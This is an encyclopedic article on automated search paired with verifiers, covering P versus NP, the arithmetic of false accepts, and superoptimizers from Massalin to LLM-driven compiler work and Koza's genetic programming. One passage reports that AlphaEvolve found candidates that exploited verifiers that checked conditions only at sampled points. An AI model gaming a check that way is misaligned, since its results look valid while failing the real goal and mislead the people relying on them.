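# Automated verifiers and search-based discovery in mathematics and computing

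## Finding an answer and checking one

Automated search with a verifier is a method for discovering algorithms, designs and mathematical objects. One program proposes answers, another checks each one, and they repeat this thousands or billions of times without a person judging any of the answers. Programmers have used the method since 1987 to find very short pieces of machine code, and mathematicians now use it to find mathematical objects and proofs.

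A *candidate* is a proposed answer, such as a program, a circuit, a set of points or a proof. The *generator* is whatever proposes candidates, and the *verifier* is the program that accepts, rejects or scores them without human judgment. Many verifiers are *evaluators*, which run a candidate and return a number called the *score*. The goal of the search is to raise or lower the score.

A small ruler puzzle has all of these parts. A ruler six units long has a mark at each end, and the goal is to add two more marks at whole-number positions so that the six distances between pairs of marks are all different. The ten ways to place the two inner marks are the candidates. The score is the number of different distances, so a perfect score is 6. Suppose the search starts with marks at 0, 2, 4 and 6. The distances are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6, which scores 3. Moving the mark at 4 to 3 changes the distances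 to 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, which scores 5, so the search keeps that change. Moving the mark at 2 to 1 still scores 5, so the search undoes that move. Moving the mark at 3 to 5 gives marks at 0, 2, 5 and 6, with distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the search ends after four checks.

The finished ruler is a small *construction*, an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. Here it proves that four marks with all distances different fit on a ruler of length six. The check cannot show that six is the shortest possible length. That takes a separate argument, which is easy in this case because four marks make six distances, and a ruler of length five allows only five different whole-number distances.

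*Local search*, or hill climbing, makes small changes to a candidate and keeps the improvements. It can get stuck at a candidate that no single change improves, even when better ones exist elsewhere. *Evolutionary search* reduces that risk by keeping a population of candidates. In each round, the program copies some of the better candidates with alterations (mutations), sometimes combines parts of two, scores the offspring and discards the worst. In evolutionary computing, the score is called *fitness*.

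For decades the mutations were mostly random. Newer systems make them with a *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment. It writes by picking one fragment after another, partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different program each time. Its changes usually leave a program that at least runs, whereas random changes to a program's text usually break it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. The model reads some of the better programs in the population and writes modified versions, which an evaluator runs and scores.

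### The gap between finding and checking

Multiplying 1009 by 1013 takes one line of arithmetic and gives 1,022,117. Going back from the product to the factors takes longer. The plain method, trial division, tries the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to the square root, which is about 1,011. There are 169 primes in that range, and because the smaller factor happens to be the last of them, the method needs all 169 divisions. With larger numbers the two jobs drift apart fast. For two 100-digit primes, schoolbook multiplication takes about 10,000 single-digit products, while trial division would have to go through more than 10^96 primes. (Much better factoring methods exist, but they too slow down badly as the numbers grow.)

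The *P versus NP* question is whether such gaps between finding and checking are unavoidable. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P equals NP, then whenever solutions to a problem can be checked quickly, they can also be found quickly.

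Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the question for the Clay Millennium Prize, defines NP through a checking relation R(w, y). The answer for an input w is yes exactly when some y of polynomially bounded length satisfies R, and a computer can test R in polynomial time. For factoring, w is the number and y is a divisor other than 1 and w. A computer can establish in polynomial time that such a divisor exists without finding one, but Cook says a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it is unlikely. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding such divisors.

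Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks as the year's most important result in its field so far. Whether P equals NP was still open on December 3, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime. He also points out that an answer might change little in practice, because an algorithm that showed the classes to be equal could be too slow for anyone to run, and if they differ, existing solvers could still do well enough on the problems people care about.

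Cook remarks in passing that a fast algorithm for NP problems would find formal proofs, because a computer can recognize a formal proof quickly. It would also help design airplane wings or compose music, but only to the extent that someone can write an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good wing or a good piece. Any search with a verifier has the same limit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of open mathematical problems, uses the term *generator–verifier gap* for problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics have no such gap, because these problems call for a proof of a general statement and no single object would settle them.

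### What a budget buys

Let g be the cost of proposing one candidate and v the cost of checking it. A budget B then buys

N = B / (g + v)

tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Two of the ten ruler placements work, so a random guess succeeds with probability p = 0.2, and at least one of five independent guesses succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Iyengar (2026) uses the same calculation in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* to decide how a language model should divide its computing budget between writing answers and checking them.

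The slower of the two steps is the one that matters. The table assumes one machine running for a day (86,400 seconds) on a problem where one candidate in 10,000 succeeds.

| Search | g (seconds) | v (seconds) | Tries, N | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation, slow simulation | 0.001 | 10 | 8,639 | 58% |
| The same, simulation twice as fast | 0.001 | 5 | 17,276 | 82% |
| Language model, quick check | 10 | 0.001 | 8,639 | 58% |
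| The same, check twice as fast | 10 | 0.0005 | 8,639 | 58% |

With the slow simulation, v is the bottleneck, and an engineer who halves it doubles the number of tries. With the language model, g is the bottleneck, and a faster check does not help. Georgiev and colleagues faced the second problem, because a call to a language model usually takes far longer than evaluating a graph. To get around it, they had the model write programs that search for graphs, and let each program run for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. If the model needs 10 seconds to write a program and each program tries a million graphs, the system can run 785 programs in a day and try 785 million graphs.

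Researchers can also spend money on a stronger model to raise p, the chance that a single call succeeds. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed roughly twice as many calls, so it was much cheaper overall. On a harder problem, it never produced the most elaborate constructions, and spending more on calls to a model doesn't help when its p is zero.

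The formula holds for one problem with one value of p, and the most common mistake is to use an average over many problems instead. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, which solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. With p set to 27%, the formula predicts that ten tries should solve 96% of the problems. Using the solve rate measured for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and extra tries on those rarely help.

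The model does predict that, other things being equal, fields with cheap checks should advance faster; whether they have is an empirical matter.

### How search magnifies a verifier's errors

A *false accept* is a candidate that passes the verifier but does not meet the real goal. Suppose the ruler's verifier has a bug and compares only the three gaps between neighboring marks. It accepts 0, 1, 3 and 6, whose gaps are 1, 2 and 3, even though the distance 3 occurs twice, from 0 to 3 and from 3 to 6. This verifier accepts six of the ten candidates, and two of those six are correct.

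In general, let p be the rate of genuine finds and e the rate at which the verifier accepts the rest. If it accepts every genuine find, the genuine share of what it accepts is

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

For the faulty ruler check, p is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the formula gives one third, which matches the count. Both values are far smaller in real searches, and the genuine share can be low even when the verifier rarely errs. Suppose p is 10^-6 and e is 10^-5, so the verifier wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 100,000. Ten million machine-made candidates then contain about 10 genuine finds and yield about 100 false accepts, so about 9% of the accepted candidates are genuine. If an expert submitted ideas of which one in ten was right, 99.99% of the ideas the same verifier accepted would be genuine.

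More computing does not raise that share, because N does not appear in the formula. After a million tries, the accepted candidates include a genuine find with probability 63%, and after ten million this is nearly certain, but a random pick from them is still genuine only 9% of the time. Iyengar extends the result to verifiers that also reject some correct answers, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same limit for a system that keeps sampling until something passes. The measured gap between generating a correct answer and selecting one can be wide. On MATH, the chance that at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples is correct rises to 98%, while the accuracy of picking the most common answer stays near 43%.

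*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers the harm done when an imperfect verifier accepts a language model's wrong answer. The longer sampling continues without an accepted answer, the less likely a correct solution becomes and the more likely a false accept becomes. If the penalty for a false accept is ten times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of samples for almost every model is zero.

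A second, slower check is the obvious remedy. It is practical because it runs only on the candidates the first one accepted, about 110 out of ten million in the example above. If the second verifier passes one in a thousand wrong candidates, the genuine share rises from 9% to 99%. This works only if the two verifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is hard to achieve. When Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of mathematical answers, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them.

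The analysis so far treats candidates as random draws. A search that climbs toward higher scores is more vulnerable to the verifier's errors, because it keeps the candidates the verifier rates best and looks for more near them. Iyengar shows that if a system submits its top-scoring candidate, its success in the long run depends on how reliable the verifier is at the very top of its scale, whatever its average reliability. That is where *exploits* collect, which are candidates that score well because of a flaw in the verifier. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with AlphaEvolve. Some of their verifiers tested a condition such as "this function is never negative" only at a finite set of points, and the system found candidates that took advantage of the approximation.

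### Four kinds of verifier

How strongly a passed check supports a claim depends on what the verifier computes. The ruler check is an *exact evaluator*, which takes an explicit object and computes its score in exact arithmetic. If the code is right, the object has that score, regardless of who or what proposed it. But the code may be wrong, use rounded decimals where the claim needs exact numbers, or measure something slightly different from what its author intended. Some evaluators only look exact. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark that accepts a proposed formula if it agrees with a known numerical value to many digits. Such agreement is strong evidence for the formula but not a proof. Verifiers can also miss correct solutions, and in July 2026 the maintainers of another benchmark withdrew two problems because the verifiers could not reliably recognize them.

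A *simulator* uses an approximate model of the world or of a machine to predict how a candidate will behave. Passing guarantees good behavior only in that model. *Simulator error* is the difference between the prediction and what really happens, and it can come from the size of the simulator's time steps. A simulator that advances in steps of a hundredth of a second moves an object traveling at 50 meters per second half a meter at a time, so the object can jump through a ten-centimeter wall. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) makes a similar point about predictive models in science, where a candidate that passes has the model's support but not experimental proof that it works.

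Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software in which people or machines write statements and proofs in a formal language. Its *kernel* is the small trusted part that checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom also use a separate program to confirm that the submission proves exactly the stated theorem and adds no extra axioms. However, a formal statement may be *misformalized*, meaning that it differs in meaning from the informal theorem. A proof of it then doesn't establish the intended result, even if every step is correct. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), considers this a more serious worry than bugs in Lean. Proof checkers also can't confirm a correct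 argument if nobody manages to write it out formally.

An *equivalence checker* decides whether two programs give the same output on every input. Ordinary software tests run a program on selected inputs, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that these tests can miss edge cases. For example, a processor can halve a whole number by dividing it by two or by shifting its binary digits one place to the right, which is often faster. The two methods agree on every positive number. On −3, however, division in many programming languages rounds toward zero and gives −1, while the shift rounds down and gives −2. A test suite with only positive inputs would accept the shift as a replacement for division, but an equivalence checker would report a counterexample such as −3.

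For an 8-bit input, the checker can try all 256 values. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, so the checker has to analyze the instructions instead. It typically builds a logical formula that is true exactly when the outputs differ, then shows that no input makes the formula true. This is a hard search, and v can be large. For programs with loops, no algorithm can decide every case. The guarantee also covers only what the formula describes, so if its author has misunderstood an instruction, the checker will accept code that fails on the real chip. Superoptimizers, which look for the shortest or fastest machine code for a given task, need this kind of check, but the early ones largely lacked it.

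## Searching for the shortest machine code, 1987 to 2026

Compilers translate programs into machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and the result is often longer than necessary. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) presented a program that looks for the shortest version by exhaustive search. Given a piece of machine code for the Motorola 68020 processor, the program outputs the shortest code it can find that computes the same function.

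The user picks a subset of the processor's instructions. The superoptimizer generates every one-instruction program from that subset, then every two-instruction program, and so on, and compares each with the original. Because it tries programs in order of length, the first match is the shortest that the subset allows.

The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so the search skips sequences that cannot occur in a shortest program. For example, copying X to Y and then Y back to X has the same effect as the first copy alone, so any program containing that pair has a shorter equivalent, which the search has already tried. The superoptimizer marks such sequences in a table with one bit for every combination of instructions, and rejects any candidate that contains a marked combination.

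Massalin's main example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it. By Massalin's estimate most programmers would need eight and clever ones six, usually with conditional jumps. The superoptimizer found four instructions and no jumps:

```
add.l   d0,d0     d0 + d0          -> d0
subx.l  d1,d1     d1 - d1 - carry  -> d1
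negx.l  d0        0 - d0 - carry   -> d0
addx.l  d1,d1     d1 + d1 + carry  -> d1
```

The input x starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1. The carry is a one-bit flag that an instruction sets to 1 when an addition overflows 32 bits or a subtraction borrows. Doubling a negative number moves its sign bit, the leftmost of the 32, into the carry.

| After | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
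| add | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| subx | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| addx | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

### Replacing the proof with a test

Massalin's first version proved that two programs were equivalent by writing each one's output as a Boolean expression in the input bits and checking that the expressions matched term by term. Instructions such as addition can produce expressions with about 2^31 terms. This version checked about 40 candidates a second, which was enough for programs of up to three instructions.

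The next version ran each candidate on a few inputs and checked the results. Massalin chose the inputs by hand so that most wrong programs would fail on the first or second. For signum, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate programs that always return the same answer or return their input. Candidates that passed then had to give the right answer for every number from −1024 to 1024. This version checked 50,000 candidates a second and found programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

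The new test was 1,250 times faster, but speed alone accounts for only part of that gain. If there are ten choices for each position in the program, every extra instruction multiplies the work by ten, so the faster test extends the search by about three instructions, from three to six. Longer runs could have added another three. The slow version would need only 28 seconds to check all programs of up to three instructions, while six hours at the higher speed is enough for all programs of up to nine. Checking all programs of up to 12 instructions without pruning would take about 257 days. To finish in six hours, pruning would have to remove all but about one program in a thousand.

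These figures are rough, because Massalin does not report how long the three-instruction searches ran or how many choices there were at each position. Ten choices is probably too low. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, note that Massalin's long searches used only 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, but most of these can act on several registers. With 100 choices per position, the faster test lets the search reach programs only one and a half instructions longer, and pruning and the small instruction set must account for much more of the increase.

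Unlike the Boolean check, the faster test did not guarantee that a program was correct. Programs that passed it hardly ever failed the Boolean check, so Massalin dropped that check and inspected the results by hand, without ever finding a wrong one. But the tests stopped at −1024, so they would not have caught a signum program that gave the wrong answer for −2^31, the lowest 32-bit number. Doubling that number gives 0, so after the signum program's first instruction, d0 holds the same value as when x is zero. The program still returns −1, because the carry left by the second instruction forces the third to borrow.

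### From tests back to proofs

Massalin's fast version had to run on the same kind of processor it was generating code for. Granlund and Kenner removed that restriction in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992) by simulating the instructions in C. Their GNU superoptimizer also generates fewer useless candidates, because each instruction may read only the inputs and values that earlier instructions produced. That still left 100 to 1,000 choices at each step, and searching for a five-instruction sequence with three inputs could take most of an hour.

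Even short sequences were useful. On IBM's RS/6000 processor, the search found ways to do all 16 comparisons between whole numbers in at most three instructions, without jumps. Conversations with some of the processor's architects had led Granlund and Kenner to believe that many of these sequences did not exist. They added the new sequences to GCC, the GNU C compiler.

Granlund and Kenner also found that some of Massalin's programs were not the shortest. Massalin's code for multiplying by 625 has seven instructions. The 68020 has an instruction for calculating addresses that can also multiply by five, and because 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, using it reduces the total to six. An exhaustive search covers only the instructions its author includes. Like Massalin, Granlund and Kenner relied on tests, and they advised readers to check every sequence by hand.

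Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001) instead used an automatic theorem prover to generate code in their system, Denali. They intended it for inner loops and critical subroutines that programmers would otherwise write by hand. Denali searches only among programs that it can derive from the original through rules that preserve meaning, such as replacing x × 2 with x + x, so every candidate is correct if the rules are. According to Schkufza and colleagues, the drawback is that experts have to write the rules, and the search can't find improvements that the rules don't cover.

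A *peephole optimizer* is the part of a compiler that replaces short sequences of instructions with better ones, using a list of rewrite rules. By 2006, hand-written lists held hundreds of rules. Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, proposed running a superoptimizer in advance to fill a database with thousands or even millions of rules, so that the compiler only has to look them up. Their system handled sequences of up to six instructions and replaced them with at most three. It also brought back the proof that the two sequences are equivalent. Test cases quickly removed most candidates, and an equivalence checker then examined the promising ones.

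### STOKE

Schkufza and colleagues kept the two-stage check but gave up exhaustive search. Their system, STOKE, repeatedly makes a random change to a program for Intel-compatible processors. It may change an operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction. The score is a cost, which the search tries to lower:

c(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

Here R is the candidate, eq(R) measures how far its output is from correct, and perf(R) estimates how long it takes to run. STOKE computes eq(R) by running the candidate on test cases, 32 by default, and counting the output bits that differ from the original program's. It adds penalties for errors such as reading invalid memory. A correct value in the wrong register adds only three points, so the search can keep a useful calculation and fix its destination later. For perf(R), STOKE adds up the average time each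 instruction takes.

If the current program is R and the changed one is R*, STOKE accepts the change with probability

min(1, exp(−β(c(R*) − c(R)))),

where β is 0.1. (One equation in the paper prints a ratio of the two costs, but the others imply this difference.) A change that lowers the cost always goes through. One that raises it by 10 has a 37% chance, and one that raises it by 50 has a 0.7% chance. Accepting some bad changes lets the search get away from programs that no single change improves.

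The same rule saves time on testing. STOKE draws the random number p, which helps determine whether it accepts a candidate, before running any tests. It uses p to calculate the highest cost it could accept, c(R) − ln(p)/β, and stops testing as soon as the running total passes that limit. On one benchmark this nearly tripled the number of candidates per second.

STOKE calls its equivalence checker only for candidates that pass every test case. The checker could do fewer than 100 checks a second, which was far too slow for the inner loop. STOKE's emulator ran almost 500,000 test cases a second, or about 15,000 candidates if each went through all 32. If the checker finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the test cases, so the faulty candidate no longer passes. Schkufza and colleagues found that a few failed proofs were usually enough to make the tests reliable.

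Their best-known result is an optimized version of a routine in the cryptographic library OpenSSL for Montgomery multiplication, a method of modular arithmetic. Starting from 116 lines of unoptimized code, STOKE found an 11-instruction version. It was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the code GCC produced at its -O3 optimization level, and slightly faster than the library's handwritten version. STOKE's version used a single instruction to compute a 128-bit product that GCC's code combined from four smaller multiplications.

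No series of short, correct rewrites leads from GCC's version to STOKE's, so a database of peephole rules would not have found it. A random search that starts from the original is also very unlikely to find it. STOKE therefore first searches from random instructions for correct programs, ignoring speed. A second phase then makes those programs faster. Each phase ran for up to 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

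Counting wrong bits can also mislead the search. When rounding a number up to the next power of two, the right answer always has exactly one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns 0 is only one bit off on every test. Its low error count gives no information about how to calculate the answer. For this reason, the phase that starts from random code failed on three of 25 bit-manipulation problems. The equivalence checker would reject the program that returns 0, but that doesn't help the search find a better one.

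The checker cannot handle loops, so STOKE optimizes only stretches of code without them. In a program that doubles every number in a linked list, STOKE left in instructions that copy a pointer to and from memory on every pass, and the result was slower than GCC's. The checker also assumes that programs access the stack, the memory for temporary values, only at fixed distances from the stack pointer. Because its theorem prover could not reason about several 64-bit multiplications at once, the checker treats multiplication as an unknown operation that gives equal results for equal inputs. This shortcut can make it reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one.

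Neither the tests nor the proof shows that the new code is faster. STOKE estimates running time by adding up instruction times, which ignores the processor's ability to run several instructions at once. The estimate was least accurate for programs with unusually high or low parallelism of this kind. To correct for this, STOKE times the programs whose final cost is within 20% of the lowest and returns the fastest.

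### Language models and Alive2

Superoptimizers that prove their results correct are still slow. According to *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026), they can take hours and call a solver for every candidate, so people use them on small pieces of code and outside everyday compilation. A language model can reduce the number of candidates by proposing better ones.

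Most of this work concerns LLVM, a compiler framework for languages including C, C++, Rust and Swift. LLVM optimizes programs in an intermediate language before turning them into machine code. Its developers check proposed rewrites with Alive2, a tool similar to an equivalence checker. Because some operations, such as division by zero, have no defined result in LLVM, Alive2 checks for *refinement* rather than strict equivalence. The new code must match the old wherever the old code's result is defined, but may differ elsewhere.

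*LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for rewrites that LLVM had missed. The system extracts short sequences of instructions from real programs and prompts the model for a better version of each. LLVM's own optimizer checks the syntax and tidies up the answer. A quick filter discards versions that are unchanged or look slower, and Alive2 tries to prove the rest correct. If the proof fails, the model gets the counterexample and one more attempt.

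One of the rewrites simplifies code that takes the maximum of a number and 1, doubles the result, and then takes the maximum of that and 16. The first step is unnecessary because an input of 0 produces 16 with or without it. Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM, could not find this rewrite because it did not support the maximum instruction.

On 25 missed optimizations that people had already reported, LPO found 22 across all six language models, against 15 for Souper. The best model found 21 of them at least once in five rounds and averaged 15.6 per round. Without feedback from failed attempts, its average fell to 10.4. With a small commercial model, LPO processed 5,000 code sequences in 9.3 hours, or 6.7 seconds each, for about $5.40. Souper took 184 seconds per sequence when it looked for replacements of up to three instructions, and timed out on 616 of them.

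Over eleven months, LPO found 62 new missed optimizations, of which LLVM's developers confirmed 28 and fixed another 13. It also found a bug in Alive2. One fix affected more than 3,000 files in a collection of real programs, but none of the fixes that Xu and colleagues timed on a standard benchmark suite gave a significant speedup. They suspect LLVM is already so mature that a few small rewrites make little difference. A year of changes to LLVM also made no significant difference on the same benchmarks.

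A discovered rewrite often applies only to particular numbers, and someone has to turn it into a general rule. For example, with ⊕ for "exclusive or" and & for "and" on binary digits, LLVM can replace ((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 with (x & 94) ⊕ 53. The general rule allows any constants A, B and C in place of 173, 94 and 57, and replaces 53 with (A & B) ⊕ C. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose such rules and Alive2 to check them. The system generalized 90 of 102 rewrites. Of the 81 that involved only whole numbers, it generalized 74, compared with 35 for Hydra, an earlier system that searches by enumeration.

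Writing the rule into the compiler is harder. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, tested coding agents on 19 such jobs, with three attempts at each. They checked the results with Alive2 and a running-time estimator, on up to 1,000 variations of the original test cases per job. GPT-5.4 did best on safety. On 79% of the jobs, at least one of its patches introduced no errors or estimated slowdowns. The agent that most often also matched the human developer's improvement used Gemini 3 Flash, and it did so on 42% of the jobs. Newer models have since replaced both.

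LLVM's ordinary tests were a poor guide to these results. One patch passed them even though it left a redundant comparison in the code. Another failed even though its answer was better than the one in the test. The task was to add eight copies of a one-bit number, which always gives 0 because one-bit arithmetic keeps only the last binary digit. The agent's patch returned 0 directly, but the test required a longer calculation that counts bits. LLVM later accepted a change that makes the compiler use the simpler answer.

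For longer programs, researchers often still settle for tests. *SuperCoder* (2025) reports on language models that rewrote 8,072 assembly programs averaging 130 lines, far beyond the 12 instructions that Massalin reached. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 51.5% of them. A much smaller model started at 61.4% and reached 95.0% after training that rewarded correct output and speed. Its average speedup over GCC's -O3 was 1.46 times. Some of the programs that passed may still be wrong on other inputs. *LLM VeriOpt* (2026) uses formal verification to guide the training instead.

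Alive2 cannot settle every case either. It checks numbers of one fixed size at a time, follows loops only for a set number of rounds, and can run out of time on complicated arithmetic. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Liao, Xu and colleagues tried it on 30 correct rewrites without loops, all with fixed number sizes, and it proved 20. In their own system, a language model writes a proof or proposes a counterexample, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result. The system gave a machine-checked verdict on 147 of 148 rewrites, half of them wrong, in a set that included rules for numbers of any size and some rewrites with loops.

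## Genetic programming and designs tested in simulation, 1992 to 2010

*Genetic programming* starts with only a way to score programs and tries to evolve one that scores well. Unlike a superoptimizer, it does not need a working program to start from. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, set out the method in a 1992 book. Over the next two decades he and others used it to design circuits, lenses and antennas, usually with a simulator as the evaluator.

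Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary search that stores each program as a tree. In the tree for x × x + 1, the plus sign is at the top, with one branch for x × x and another for 1. The first trees are random, and those with better scores are more likely to become parents. *Crossover* swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another. If x × x + 1 and 3 × (x − 2) swap the branches x × x and x − 2, their offspring are (x − 2) + 1 and 3 × (x × x). Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Every branch is a complete expression, so the offspring still run.

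One of Koza's early test problems was the 11-multiplexer. The program receives 11 bits, three of which give the address of one of the other eight, and must return the bit at that address. The score is the number of correct answers on all 2,048 possible inputs, so a perfect score proves the program correct. Koza's system needed 46,667 evaluations on average. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, solved the same problem with plain hill climbing in 19,235. Their method changed one randomly chosen part of a single program tree at a time. Within 40,000 evaluations it succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 28% for genetic programming.

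*Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem* (Lang, 1995) reported a similar result on a task from Koza's book. Lang's method crossed the best program so far with random ones, and its success suggests that pieces of other good programs had no special value for that task. Both comparisons used small logic problems with exact evaluators, so they don't show that hill climbing would have done better on circuits or antennas. But they do show that a good result from genetic programming is not by itself evidence that crossover or large populations helped.

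### Growing a circuit from a tree

In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues evolved trees of instructions for building circuits. A tree cannot represent a circuit directly because circuits contain loops and trees do not. Each circuit starts as an *embryo* with an input, an output, a few fixed resistors and at least one wire that the instructions can modify. One instruction might turn the wire into a capacitor, with a side branch of the tree calculating the capacitor's value. Others duplicate a component in series or in parallel, or connect a point to ground. When all the instructions have run, the system passes a list of the components and their connections to SPICE, a standard circuit simulator.

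One of their tasks was a lowpass filter, which lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. It had to pass everything below 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) and block everything above 2,000. SPICE calculated the output voltage at 101 frequencies. The target was 1 volt at the 61 frequencies up to 1,000 hertz and 0 volts at the 35 from 2,000 hertz up, while the five in between did not count. The score was the sum of the deviations from these targets, so lower was better. Deviations larger than the permitted 30 millivolts in the low range or 1 millivolt in the high range were multiplied by ten. An output of 0.98 volts in the low range added 0.02 to the score, but 0.96 volts added 0.4. Circuits that SPICE could not simulate, including most of the random ones at the start, received a penalty score of 100 million.

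The population was 640,000 circuits, spread over 64 processors. The best of the initial random circuits had a single capacitor between the signal path and ground, which weakens high frequencies a little. After 32 generations, or about 21 million circuits, the search had found a filter that met the requirement at every frequency, with an average deviation of 0.08 millivolts. It was a ladder with seven rungs, each with an inductor in the signal path that held back high frequencies and a capacitor that drained them to ground. George Campbell had patented this arrangement in 1917.

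To get a highpass filter instead of a lowpass one, Koza and colleagues changed only the score. The search then put capacitors in the signal path and inductors between the path and ground, as engineers do. They had given the search no rules of circuit theory, although the SPICE simulator has the relevant physics built in.

### Koza's count of human-competitive results

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results, in fields from lens design to quantum algorithms, that each met at least one of eight criteria for being "human-competitive". The "Humies", an annual award for evolutionary computing that began in 2004, use the same criteria. *Analyzing a decade of Human-competitive ("HUMIE") winners*, by Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, counts how often the winners up to 2013 met each criterion, and many met several.

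| Criterion | Winners |
|---|---|
| A. Was patented in the past, improves on a patent, or could be patented today | 10 |
| B. At least equals a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new science | 20 |
| C. At least equals an entry in an archive kept by an international panel of experts | 8 |
| D. Is publishable as new science, even ignoring that a machine made it | 29 |
| E. At least equals the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better | 25 |
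| F. At least equals something that counted as an achievement when it was first discovered | 25 |
| G. Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field | 26 |
| H. Holds its own in a regulated contest with people or human-written programs | 9 |

The criteria do not require novelty. Of Koza's 76 results, 31 involved patents, and 29 of those matched or infringed existing patents. The other two were new inventions concerning controllers for industrial machinery, and they received a US patent in 2005.

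Most of the reinvented designs were not copies of the originals. Koza's group ran the search on six tasks based on recent circuit patents and six based on lens patents. In each set, only one of the six designs infringed the original patent. Koza explains that a specification usually has many solutions and that nothing in the search favors the one a person thought of. He adds that the score generally leaves out some of what the human inventor considered. A design that matches a patent's function in simulation may therefore lack other qualities that made the invention useful.

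### Did faster computers produce the discoveries?

Koza argues that the results followed the growth of computing power. He cites his own group, which produced 28 of the results between 1987 and 2002 on five successive computers. The table gives his figures for each computer in petacycles (10^15 processor cycles) per day. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how long each machine would need for a run of 100 petacycles, the amount the group used on each of the six recent circuit patents.

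| Computer | Years | Petacycles per day | Results | Time for 100 petacycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | 127 years |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | 14 years |
| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | 227 days |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | 31 days |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | 3.3 days |

The first machine solved only toy problems. Later machines reproduced inventions patented in the twentieth century, and then ones patented in the twenty-first. The two new inventions came from a 28.8-day run on the largest machine, compared with an average of 3.4 days for the group's runs.

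The last column is the best support for Koza's argument, because the later circuits were out of reach of the early machines with the methods he used. It also bears on the cost of checking. Koza notes that for most of the 76 results the simulators used the majority of the computer time, so a faster machine mainly meant cheaper evaluations. (He also warns that a cycle on one machine does not do the same amount of work as a cycle on another.)

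The number of results is weaker evidence. From the second machine to the fifth, computing power rose 1,500-fold, while the number of results per year rose only about ninefold. That increase may also have causes other than computing power. Koza chose the problems and could pick harder ones as his machines improved, and his group changed its methods over the same years. His list includes successes but not failed attempts, so it gives no success rate.

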